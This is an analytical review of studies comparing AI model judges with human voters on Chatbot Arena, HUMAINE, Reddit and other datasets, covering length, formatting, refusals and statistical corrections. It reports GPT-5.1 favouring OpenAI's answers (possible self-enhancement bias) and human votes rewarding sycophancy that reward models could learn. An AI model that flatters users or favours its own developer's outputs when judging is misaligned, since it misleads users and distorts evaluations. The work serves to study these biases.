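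For GPT-5.1, the sparse autoencoder's AUC is 0.11 above guessing, while the supervised features' AUC is 0.31 above it. By this rough measure, the autoencoder captures about 35% of what the supervised features do for GPT-5.1, and 44% to 47% for the other two judges. These percentages overstate what the readable features capture, because the AUC also uses the 14 features that have no reliable description. The feature gaps between people and judges therefore concern less than half of what can be predicted about a judge's choices.

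Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the supervised methods' advantage to nonlinearity, meaning that a judge's preferences are not a weighted sum of differences between answers. But the supervised network's input also includes the prompt, and the autoencoder's does not, which might explain some of the advantage. Whether an answer fits the question is easy to put into words but hard to detect from the answers alone. Movva and colleagues, however, found that including the prompt in the embeddings didn't help to predict human votes. Wedgwood and colleagues mention a logistic regression on the network's inputs, which would help to separate the two explanations, but they give no score for it.

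The supervised scores may also be too high. The team trained the network on 80% of the pairs and later tested the predictions on 20%, but didn't say whether both steps used the same split. If they drew a new split, the network had already been trained on the verdicts for about 80% of the test pairs.

A longer list might capture much more. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 kinds of human judgement, such as which academic papers win prizes. They searched repeatedly for criteria that predicted the outcomes, had a language model score the texts on each one, and compared the resulting predictions with those of a model trained directly on the texts. Criteria stated in words captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.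 The study didn't cover model judges or chatbot answers, but its results suggest that the low share for model judges is due more to the short list and the use of embeddings than to a limit on what can be put into words.

### Refusals, concreteness and empathy

The next table shows the clearest gaps between people's and judges' win-rate differences.

| Feature of the answer | Win-rate differences compared |
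|---|---|
| Fulfils a harmful or inappropriate request instead of refusing | GPT-5.1 and Claude about 6 points below people |
| Fulfils a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | Claude about 4 points below people, the others closer |
| Expresses a personal stance without mentioning AI limitations | Negative only for Claude |
| Concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, not flexibility or uncertainty | Positive for all three judges, negative for people |
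| Personal growth and resilience, not emotions, empathy or spirituality | Negative for everyone, but judges at least 7 points below people |

These gaps are small. A six-point gap means that the answer fulfilling a harmful request wins about three percentage points less often with the judge than with people. About four of the 32 features are active in each pair, so the average feature is active in an eighth of pairs. A seven-point gap on such a feature would shift the balance of verdicts by only about 0.4% of all pairs, and 18 such gaps would shift it by about 8%. But people and judges disagree on about 30% of pairs, so most of the disagreement must come from voters' individual choices or from preferences that the list misses.

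Claude's position bias could also produce some of the gaps. Claude chose the second answer in 61% of pairs, which is the rate expected if it chose the second answer regardless of content in 22% of pairs and had no position bias in the rest. In that case, all its win-rate differences would shrink by 22%. A difference of 18 points would become 14, enough to create the four-point gap on sensitive requests. Position bias explains less of GPT-5.1's six-point gap, because GPT-5.1 chose the second answer only 53% of the time. Shrinkage also can't explain why Claude's difference for personal stances, and all three judges' differences for concreteness, have the opposite sign from people's.

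Other evidence supports the human dislike of refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%. The same chatbot may refuse one risky request and answer a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so Kireyev compared how often users kept chatting after each. In seven of the 13 combinations of chatbot and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Users may mind a refusal less when, unlike Arena voters, they can't see another chatbot's answer beside it.

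The result on concreteness is harder to interpret. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's annotators favoured actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset by 17 points, which seems to contradict this result. But the description of the concreteness feature also includes structure and tradition. People could like practical steps and still dislike appeals to tradition, especially in Community Alignment, where the answers were deliberately varied in how traditional they were. According to the paper's main text, the win-rate differences hold the other features constant, but the formula in the appendix controls only for length, so other features that occur alongside these qualities could also explain the differences.

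### A preference for OpenAI's answers

GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. This comparison uses only Arena and PRISM, because one model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment. Wedgwood and colleagues treat the gap as evidence of self-enhancement bias, a judge's tendency to favour answers from itself or similar models, but think the answers' content explains part of it. In about 25% of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people did not, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active for the OpenAI answer.

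This explanation works only if the OpenAI answers refused. The paper's wording implies that they complied, and GPT-5.1 favours compliance less than people do. But "active" may mean only that the two answers differed on this feature, in either direction. The 25% should also be compared with the average feature, which is active in 12.5% of pairs.

The paper does not report whether Claude and Gemini also favoured OpenAI's answers. If they did, the 12 points would partly reflect a preference shared by all three judges, not a preference for answers from a judge's own developer. This is quite possible, because the three judges agree with one another on about 82% of pairs.

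Having two models judge the same contest between their answers helps to separate these explanations. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B preferred its own answer to Qwen2.5-7B's 54.0% of the time, while Qwen preferred its own 59.7% of the time. If they judged the same pairs, Llama's answers won 54.0% of the time with Llama as judge and 40.3% with Qwen, and the quality of the answers can't explain that gap of nearly 14 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B chose its own answers over those of Qwen2.5-72B exactly half the time, but without Qwen's verdicts or human ones, that figure doesn't show whether it was biased.

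### Why GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit voters only 30% of the time

Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments from two forums, one on academic life and one on legal advice. It agreed with the voters on only about 30% of pairs. Random guessing would give 50%, and with this many pairs, luck would rarely move the result by more than one percentage point. Always choosing the second comment would also give about 50%, provided the order was random. To reach 30%, GPT-5.1's verdicts must be systematically opposed to the labels, and the paper does not explain why.

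Agreement can fall below chance when judges rely on misleading cues. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open models on questions designed so that the better-looking answer is worse. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after the team averaged over both answer orders. Always choosing the shorter answer would have matched 79.9% of the labels. *BiasScope* used an automated search for judges' biases to build a harder benchmark, on which even strong judges were wrong more than half the time. But nobody designed the Reddit data to mislead judges, and 30% agreement is much further below chance than 45.6%.

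Wedgwood and colleagues' feature analysis suggests that voters on the academic forum preferred concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. Other analyses of Reddit votes support only part of this. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters favoured informal language by 7 points, but also favoured long explanations. Oh and colleagues, who used votes from the same academic forum, gave length a factor score of 0.151, which means that voters chose the longer comment in about 58% of pairs. If GPT-5.1 had chosen the longer comment in 75% of those pairs, it would have agreed with voters on at least 33% of them, however much their preferences differed otherwise. Controlling for word count may have distorted Wedgwood and colleagues' results for features that mostly reflect length, but it can't affect the agreement rate.

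The way Reddit votes accumulate is also an unlikely explanation. Scores are public, and a high score attracts more votes. This effect and the rule that the later comment always wins both make the labels depend less on what the comments say. That would normally push agreement towards 50%, not below it. They could push it lower only by favouring comments that GPT-5.1 dislikes, such as short, late ones. Oh and colleagues' data follow the same rule, and their eight older judges agreed with voters on 68% to 85% of pairs. Several of those figures are suspiciously similar, but all are far above 30%.

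The labels may have been reversed by mistake. The Reddit dataset records a 1 when the first comment in a pair wins, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues' formulas use 1 for a win by the second. If the team copied the labels without converting them, every vote would count for the wrong comment, and the true agreement would be about 70%, as on the other three datasets. A reversal would also fit the preference for longer comments in Oh and colleagues' data, and it would explain the odd finding that voters on the legal forum apparently gave high ratings to automated replies that pointed to outside resources. But the preference for informal language fits the labels as they stand, although Movva and colleagues measured it across many forums. Nothing in the paper confirms a mistake, but comparing a few labels with the comments' scores would show whether there was one.

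The paper's conclusions about legal advice depend on whether the labels are reversed. GPT-5.1's win-rate difference was about 16 points higher than the voters' for detailed advice that went beyond telling the user to contact the police. The gap was about the same for advice that clarified facts or formal processes instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 is more cautious than Reddit users about people taking matters into their own hands, though the first result could reflect a preference for detail. If the labels are reversed, the voters' figures change sign and these gaps could shrink or disappear. GPT-5.1's preferences would stay the same, including its strong preference against the automated replies.

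## How many dimensions human votes have, and whether length wins them

Wedgwood and colleagues' Reddit voters seemed to prefer concise comments, but most of the other human votes so far favoured longer answers. This matters for AI feedback because a model judge that favours long answers differs systematically from people only if people don't favour them too. In two large collections of votes, the results differ. The longer answer tends to win on Chatbot Arena, even when the two chatbots are equally strong, but not in HUMAINE, a study by the recruitment company Prolific.

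### Length and formatting in Arena's ranking

In August 2024, Arena's operators wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: length in tokens (words or parts of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

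Here s is a chatbot's score, as before, and each z is a relative difference between the two answers, rescaled so that the weights are comparable:

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

With this formula, the difference between 40 and 20 tokens is large, while the difference between 520 and 500 is tiny. The regression estimates the chatbots' scores and the weights γ together, so each weight measures how much a feature adds when the chatbots' strength is held constant.

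| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects votes far more than formatting does. If two chatbots are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer wins about 56% of the time. The weight on lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, so much of their apparent appeal comes from answers with lists being longer.

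The adjustment changed some chatbots' rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and almost zero for emojis. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style weights "fairly stable" up to July 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in August 2025 the team stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search chatbots, because style had different effects there. In May 2026, it added two corrections for votes that interrupt an ordinary one-to-one chat. They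 account for a bias towards the left-hand answer and an advantage for chatbots from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies.

Controlling for style can remove some real quality from a score. LMSYS points out, for example, that explaining a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied a broader set of controls to votes on Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. Controlling for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better.

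### HUMAINE's recruited voters

Arena's votes come from whoever visits the site. Prolific, which recruits and pays people to take part in research, built HUMAINE to hear from a broader public. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how it works. Prolific recruits participants in the UK and the US in groups balanced by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and pays them £9 an hour. Each participant picks a topic and sends the same messages to two anonymous chatbots for at least three turns. The median conversation has six turns, and the whole task takes about 15 minutes.

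The participant then says which chatbot was better, or calls a tie, on four dimensions: task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity and adaptiveness; and trust, ethics and safety. A fifth question asks for the overall winner. In the data Petrova and colleagues analysed, participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety but only 10% on the overall winner.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 23,707 people, 51 chatbots and 50,769 votes that named an overall winner, with data up to June 2026. Prolific has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI developers access to participants. Its sales page, *For gaps that automation can't fix*, advertises more than 300,000 participants and a service in which people chosen for their discernment judge whether an output is "good, or just liked". The HUMAINE report draws the same distinction between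 preference and "taste".

### One overall impression and 21 kinds of reason

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why people's answers to several questions go together. In HUMAINE, a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings. The simplest model of such a factor is:

rating = λ × (overall impression) + (something specific to that rating)

If everything is measured in standard deviations, λ² is the share of a rating's variance that the overall impression explains. If all five ratings depended equally on the overall impression, λ² would be 0.65 and any two ratings would have a correlation of 0.65, so someone who preferred a chatbot's communication style would usually prefer its reasoning too.

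Prolific calls this a halo effect, in which people form one impression and let it influence every rating. The correlations would look the same if some chatbots were better at everything. The fifth question also inflates the figure, since a person's overall winner should match their other ratings. But an earlier pilot study, in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 qualities, also found that people made few fine distinctions. When Petrova and colleagues tried to fit a model with five separate factors, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings gave no basis for treating these as separate qualities.

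The remaining 35% of the variance is not all noise. Prolific sorted 48,864 decisive votes by how well the four dimensions agreed with the overall vote. In about 42% of votes, the overall winner also won on at least three dimensions and lost on none. In another 41%, it won on fewer dimensions and tied on the rest. In the remaining 17%, the person preferred the losing chatbot on at least one dimension, so they must have weighed one quality against another.

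*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) seems to find many more dimensions in human votes. Vodrahalli and colleagues started from the same release of Arena votes that Li and colleagues used, and kept 18,319 English, single-question conversations with a clear winner. They told GPT-4o which answer the user had preferred and asked for the likely reasons. GPT-4o then grouped the resulting 4,469 differently worded preferences into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of conversations. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%), and most conversations had two categories.

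The paper reports that these 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 preferences, but the counts in its tables add up to 2,752, or 62%. The higher figure may reflect how often each preference occurred, since the categories the team dropped were rare.

The two results are compatible because they count different things. The 21 categories describe reasons for liking an answer, while the single factor describes how one person's ratings rise and fall together. One voter may like an answer for its humour and another for its accuracy, but both can form a single overall impression, just as the Bradley-Terry regression combines many features into one score. HUMAINE also couldn't have found 21 factors, because it asked only five questions. The 21 categories may not be independent either, since Vodrahalli and colleagues selected them for being common, even though they call them a "basis", a term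 that implies independence in mathematics. Clarity and thoroughness, for example, might usually go together.

It is also unclear whether these reasons influenced the votes. The team told GPT-4o which answer had won before asking it for "stylistic" reasons, and that wording may have led it to leave out other kinds. As a check, the team showed 50 people the same kind of pair, told them which answer had won, and asked them to select likely reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, but they too were explaining someone else's choice.

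Prolific tested similar explanations more strictly. It told a language model the outcomes of votes, asked it to explain them, and turned the explanations into features, such as whether a chatbot commits to a recommendation. It then had the conversations scored on these features without revealing the winner. Predictions of the votes became 1.4 percentage points less accurate, and Prolific concluded that the explanations had been rationalisations. The 21 categories may have the same weakness, so they are better read as a list of plausible reasons than as a measure of what decides votes.

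### How stronger chatbots can make a feature look rewarded

Prolific also used 49,383 of the votes to estimate how individual features relate to winning. The next table gives these estimates as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that an answer's odds of winning are 1.28 times as high when its advantage on the feature is one standard deviation larger. The last column converts the controlled figures into the chance of beating an equally strong chatbot.

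| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | With model strength controlled | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures can be misleading because a feature may be more common among strong chatbots. Suppose people are indifferent to flattery, and a strong chatbot beats a weak one in 70% of contests. If the strong chatbot is the more flattering one in 80% of contests, the more flattering answer wins 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 62% of the time, so flattery seems to help even though it doesn't change any votes. Adding a score for each chatbot to the regression, as Arena does, removes this effect.

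In HUMAINE, the control reduces the pooled effect of sycophancy by about 60% on the log-odds scale, from 0.285 to 0.113. For the effect to fall, the more flattering chatbots must, on the whole, have been the stronger ones. Prolific attributes the drop to weak chatbots that happen to be sycophantic, but their losses would make flattery look less rewarded in the pooled votes, so the control would raise the figure. Prolific's warning that a reward model trained on those votes would learn an exaggerated reward for flattery doesn't depend on its explanation of the drop.

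Language models scored the features, which also affects what "substance" means. A model that rates an answer highly overall will probably also give it a high score for achieving the user's goal, so this score may be close to a model judge's overall verdict. If so, Prolific's finding that people reward substance, and its claim that wins on substance outnumber wins on length or flattery by about 2.5 to 1, would partly mean that people tend to agree with a model judge. The scores may also be too coarse to separate good answers from better ones. In Petrova and colleagues' earlier analysis, GPT-4.1 gave 92.6% of conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for achieving the user's goal.

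### Why length wins on Arena and not in HUMAINE

Arena's weight of 0.249 on length corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.28, the same as HUMAINE's controlled figure for substance. HUMAINE's figure for length is only 0.96. Model strength can't explain the gap with Arena, because both regressions control for it.

More likely, the two studies measured different things. Arena counted tokens, while Prolific calls its feature "verbosity (length)" and describes its surface scores as model-judged. Prolific also reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. If it had compared word counts, which are rarely equal, nearly all the other 85% would have been the shorter answer, and the odds ratio would be far below 0.94. Most pairs must therefore have counted as equally wordy, which would happen if a model graded verbosity on a coarse scale or if only large differences counted.

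A model that grades verbosity may be measuring unnecessary words as well as length. A long answer full of useful detail could then get a low verbosity grade, and its advantage would be counted under substance. Prolific itself says that long answers win when they are complete and lose when they are empty. But a preference for length can still show up when a model assesses verbosity. In MultiPref, people and GPT-4-Turbo tended to prefer the answer that Gemini had marked as more verbose. Gemini marked one answer as more verbose in nearly every pair, though, so its choices probably followed length more closely than HUMAINE's grades do.

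HUMAINE's contests were also closer, because its software pairs chatbots when the result is hard to predict, whereas Arena's votes include many mismatches. Liu (2026) analyzed about 98,000 Arena votes from 2025 and found that the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the chatbots' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of that fall probably came from removing differences in strength, because Liu's regression included no scores for the chatbots' strength. The longer answer still had an advantage in the close contests, so close pairing could reduce the effect of length but doesn't explain why the effect disappears in HUMAINE.

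The period seems to matter less. Arena's weight on length barely changed between August 2024 and April 2025. In Compar:IA data from October 2024 to July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, with the chatbots' identities and other features held constant. This figure probably understates the appeal of length, because the regression included a measure of vocabulary that automatically falls as answers get longer. Neither source reports recent votes separately, so tastes could have changed in the last year.

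Longer conversations are a more plausible explanation. Everyone in HUMAINE had at least three turns with both chatbots, but only about 18% of Arena's conversations in mid-2025 had more than one turn. After six turns, a HUMAINE participant has a dozen answers to read, and long ones may become tiring. Participants praised some chatbots as thorough but also complained about their "walls of text". On Compar:IA, bold text had a much weaker association with winning in conversations of several turns. But users decide whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations change people's tastes.

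The two groups of voters also differ in what they ask. About a quarter of Arena's prompts involve coding, and nearly half are in languages other than English. HUMAINE's participants mostly wanted information, often about health, sport or food, and only 2.4% of the conversations that Petrova and colleagues classified were requests for technical help. A programmer may need a long answer because the code is long. Age, country, education and ethnicity probably matter less than what people ask, since Prolific found that together they explain about 1% of how people judge.

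Differences in individual taste may also contribute. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* analysed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, controlling for which chatbot wrote each answer and how accurate a language model judged it to be. Users valued accuracy most, but they still differed in their taste for length. If HUMAINE's participants are more evenly divided over length than Arena's voters, their tastes would largely cancel out in the average.

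HUMAINE is therefore good evidence that people don't reward wordiness in itself, but weak evidence that longer answers don't win more often. Counting the words in its conversations and running Arena's regression on them would settle much of this, but outside researchers can't do that because Prolific doesn't release the conversations. They could instead have a model grade the verbosity of Arena's public conversations and see whether the advantage of length disappears there too.

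### A ceiling on predicting votes

Prolific also tried to predict the winner of each HUMAINE conversation from its content. Its best predictors, which used features such as length, structure, hedging and model-scored quality, were right about 66% of the time. Changing the prediction method changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and replacing the features with embeddings lowered it to about 59%. Prolific then had a model judge read both chatbots' answers and predict the winner directly, and also tried giving it the person's explanations of earlier votes. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point.

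The similarity between this ceiling and the share of the variance that the single factor explains (65%) is probably a coincidence, although Prolific suggests that the two are linked. The percentages measure different things. If HUMAINE had included the overall-winner question twice, the factor's share would almost certainly have risen, but the votes would have been no easier to predict.

If 66% really were the limit, people would have to disagree with one another often. Suppose a share p of people would choose the more popular answer in a pair. The best possible predictor always names that answer and is right with probability p, while two people agree with each other with probability:

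p² + (1 − p)²

If every pair of answers splits people 66% to 34%, two people agree only 55% of the time. If 32% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, the best predictor is still right 66% of the time, but two people also agree 66% of the time. HUMAINE can't show where agreement falls between 55% and 66%, because only the person who held a conversation votes on it. For the same reason, these data can't directly test Prolific's statement that people mostly agree on which answer is better.

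In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the reward model Athene-RM-70B matched 66.6% of human preferences, almost exactly HUMAINE's figure, but votes elsewhere are sometimes easier to predict. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a proprietary reward model picked the human winner in 74% of 376 general Arena pairs and 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs, while a public one scored 60% and 71%. The margin of error on the 74% is between four and five points, so that is clearly above 66%. HUMAINE's ceiling may be lower because its contests are closer and its conversations longer.

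A model judge that agrees with 66% of HUMAINE's votes could be close to the highest agreement possible, or it could be missing something that people respond to consistently. Prolific plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice, which would help show how much of the 34% disagreement is due to noise in the votes.

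## A statistical model of the gap between human and model judgements

Most comparisons of people and model judges measure each side's preferences separately and then look for differences. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bridge, a method that estimates the difference directly and uses it to correct the model judge's verdicts.

### From the judge's score to a human one

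Bridge assumes that people's labels depend on a hidden score, and that the judge's score is a distorted version of it:

judge's score = β × (human score) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

For a preference pair, a positive score favours answer B and a negative one favours answer A. Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, in standard deviations. The multiplier β is above 1 if the judge's scores are more extreme than people's. Each γ is the gap on one feature. It is positive if the judge gives the feature more credit than people do, and negative if it gives less. Rearranging the equation gives the human score:

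human score = (judge's score − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β

Suppose that β is 1, length is the only feature, and its gap is 0.3. If answer B is one standard deviation longer and the judge's score is 0.8, the human score is 0.5. The logistic formula converts these scores into a 69% preference for B from the judge and a 62% preference among people. If β were 2, the human score would be 0.25 and the human preference 56%.

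Cutoffs extend the model to ties and rating scales. With cutoffs at −0.5 and 0.5, for example, a score of 0 means a 38% chance of a vote for A, 24% for a tie and 38% for B. People and the judge have separate cutoffs, because a judge may call ties less readily than people do.

Fitting the model takes three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible label. For the GPT models, Maia Polo and colleagues read it from the next-word probabilities. For the other judges, they sampled 50 verdicts with written reasoning and counted them.
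2. Find the scores and cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities. With only two possible labels, the score is just the log-odds.
3. Fit an ordinal regression, a logistic regression for ordered labels, that predicts the human labels from the judge's score and the features. The weight on the judge's score is 1/β and the weight on each feature is −γ/β, which together give the gaps.

If the judge treats a feature as people do, knowing that feature shouldn't help predict the human label, and its γ should be close to zero. To test this, the team divides each estimated gap by its standard error and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With dozens of features, some will appear significant by chance, so the team applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. For GPT-4.1 on Arena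 votes, the correction reduced the number of significant features from seven to three.

### Gaps on length, creativity and bold text

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on two sets of human labels. One was BigGen Bench, with 2,780 answers that people rated from 1 to 5 using detailed criteria. The other was a sample of 5,000 single-question Arena conversations, including ties. The team started with 47 features. A program computed some of them, and GPT-4o-mini rated others, such as creativity. The team then merged closely correlated features, which left 31 for BigGen Bench and 37 for Arena.

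The table shows the features with a significant gap for every judge. It also includes GPT-4-Turbo, which the team added in an appendix.

| Judge | Arena: length | Arena: creativity and engagement | Arena: bold text | BigGen: length | BigGen: positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 | −0.39 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 | −0.83 | −0.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 | −0.43 | −0.15 |
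| LLaMA 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 | −0.78 | −0.22 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 | −0.44 | −0.18 |
| Prometheus 2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 | −0.74 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.90 | −0.55 | 0.38 | −0.49 | −0.18 |

On this evidence, every judge values length less than people do, the opposite of the worked example. On Arena, the judges also undervalue creativity and overvalue bold text, and no other feature has a significant gap. On BigGen Bench, four of the six main judges overvalue code blocks and three undervalue writing quality. The sizes of these gaps can't be compared between judges, because each γ is in units of that judge's own score.

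The creativity gap doesn't appear on BigGen Bench, where the estimates are close to zero. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that people often visit Arena for fun, while the judges had no instruction to value creativity. But the Arena prompt for LLaMA, Selene and Prometheus did ask them to consider creativity and novelty. It also asked for concise answers, which could have led these three to give less credit for length. The GPT models received a shorter prompt without either instruction and show the same gaps.

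When Maia Polo and colleagues split the Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones, no gap on the technical questions was significant after the correction. They take this as a sign that people and judges differ mainly on subjective matters, though they note that the split left less data. The smaller sample better explains the GPT judges' results, because their gaps on length were about as large on technical questions as on the others (−0.60 and −0.55 for GPT-4.1). The type of question may matter more for LLaMA, whose gap on length was −1.10 on technical questions and −2.45 on the others, and for Prometheus, with −0.92 and −1.67. But neither judge had a significant gap on the non-technical questions either.

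The list of significant features also depends on the amount of data. Without the correction for multiple tests, only 46% of the gaps that were significant in the full Arena sample were also significant in a random half of it. Of the gaps that were significant in the half-sample, 39% were not significant in the full sample.

### How random error can look like a taste for brevity

The result on length conflicts with MultiPref, where GPT-4-Turbo favoured verbose answers about as much as crowd workers did and more than experts did. The studies used different answers and voters, but part of the conflict may come from Bridge's equation, which has no term for the judge's own errors and so attributes every difference between the two scores to β or a measured feature.

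Suppose the human score is 0.5 × length plus other qualities. The judge's score is the same, including the 0.5 for length, plus an independent error that varies as much as those other qualities do. Once we subtract the part due to length, half of the remaining variation in the judge's score is real quality and half is error. The best prediction of the human score therefore gives the remainder only half its weight:

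predicted human score = 0.5 × length + 0.5 × (judge's score − 0.5 × length)

= 0.5 × (judge's score) + 0.25 × length

Bridge interprets the first weight as 1/β and the second as −γ/β, so β is 2 and γ is −0.5. The judge seems to undervalue length even though it values length exactly as people do. The same would happen with any other feature that people like.

The table fits this explanation. The length gap on Arena varies almost fourfold between judges, but the creativity gap is always between 59% and 68% of the length gap. If error were the only cause, each gap would be proportional to the weight people give the feature, so the ratio would be the same for every judge. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the similarity between judges to biases they share because of similar training, which would also fit the table.

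The gap on bold text is better evidence of a real difference. Error alone could make the gap positive only if people disliked bold text when other features were equal, but Arena's own regression gave bold text a small positive weight. In MultiPref, GPT-4-Turbo also favoured bold text more than people did.

The team's checks don't rule out the problem. In one, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the human ratings and the judge's scores, so the judge made few errors. The team then lowered the judge's scores for answers with bold text, headers or lists, and Bridge recovered each change exactly, as the algebra guarantees. When the team instead told GPT-4o-mini to penalise headers, Bridge estimated a larger penalty on lists (−3.06) than on headers (−1.01). A more direct check would put a second human voter in the judge's place. If that person also seemed to undervalue length, error would be the likely cause.

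### What a small set of human labels can improve

Bridge can also correct a judge without identifying any features. In this simpler version, every γ is zero and the human labels determine only β and the cutoffs. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it to between 20 and 320 human labels and tested it on other labels. They measured accuracy (the share of human labels predicted correctly) and calibration, which is good if outcomes to which the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

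On average across the judges, Bridge was more accurate and better calibrated than the raw verdicts on both datasets. The team plots the gains but gives no exact figures. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities did about as well as Bridge on Arena but worse on BigGen Bench. Putting up to 80 labelled examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt helped only slightly. Adding features to Bridge raised accuracy further, mainly on Arena, but most of the improvement came from the simpler version.

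This simpler correction changes how scores turn into labels. If a judge gives a 4 where people give a 3, or rarely calls a tie, moving the cutoffs makes its labels more accurate. But the judge's scores stay in the same order, so biases such as a preference for bold text remain. That makes the method more useful for reporting evaluation results than for removing biases from training labels.

Later work takes similar approaches. *CORDIAL* (2026) compares a model's rating to a reading from a noisy sensor with systematic errors in offset and gain, which correspond roughly to Bridge's cutoffs and β. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adjusts a judge's ratings so that their distribution matches that of human ratings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that correcting a judge's bias requires human labels.

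### Why correction has to be relative to people

Maia Polo and colleagues argue that developers who want a judge to match people should remove only the difference between the judge's preference and people's. Suppose the judge and people both add 0.3 to the score of an answer that is one standard deviation longer, and both give it a total of 0.5. They then agree that it has a 62% chance of winning. Removing the judge's entire preference for length would lower its score for the answer to 0.2 and its estimate to 55%, creating a gap of seven percentage points.

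If people's weight on length is h and the judge's is j, the gap between them is j − h. Removing the judge's preference for length leaves a gap of −h. If people like length, this narrows the gap only when j is more than 2h or negative. Arena's voters gave length a weight of about 0.25, so removing a judge's preference would bring it closer to them only if its weight were above 0.5 or below zero. It is unclear whether people in general reward length at all, so a correction that suits one group of voters may not suit another.

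Length-controlled AlpacaEval is a well-known example of the absolute approach. The original AlpacaEval didn't control for length, because its developers had found that people had similar biases on their data. But once it became a public leaderboard, chatbots could gain a lot from longer answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, telling the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what each chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

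log-odds of a win = (difference in strength) + φ × tanh(difference in length) + (effect of the prompt's difficulty)

The difference in length is measured in standard deviations. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and three as 0.995. After fitting the regression, the team set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates.

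With this change, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was asked for concise or detailed answers. The concise version still scored lower, perhaps because it left out useful content. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places in the ranking. The rank correlation with Arena across 38 chatbots rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase had a p-value of 0.07.

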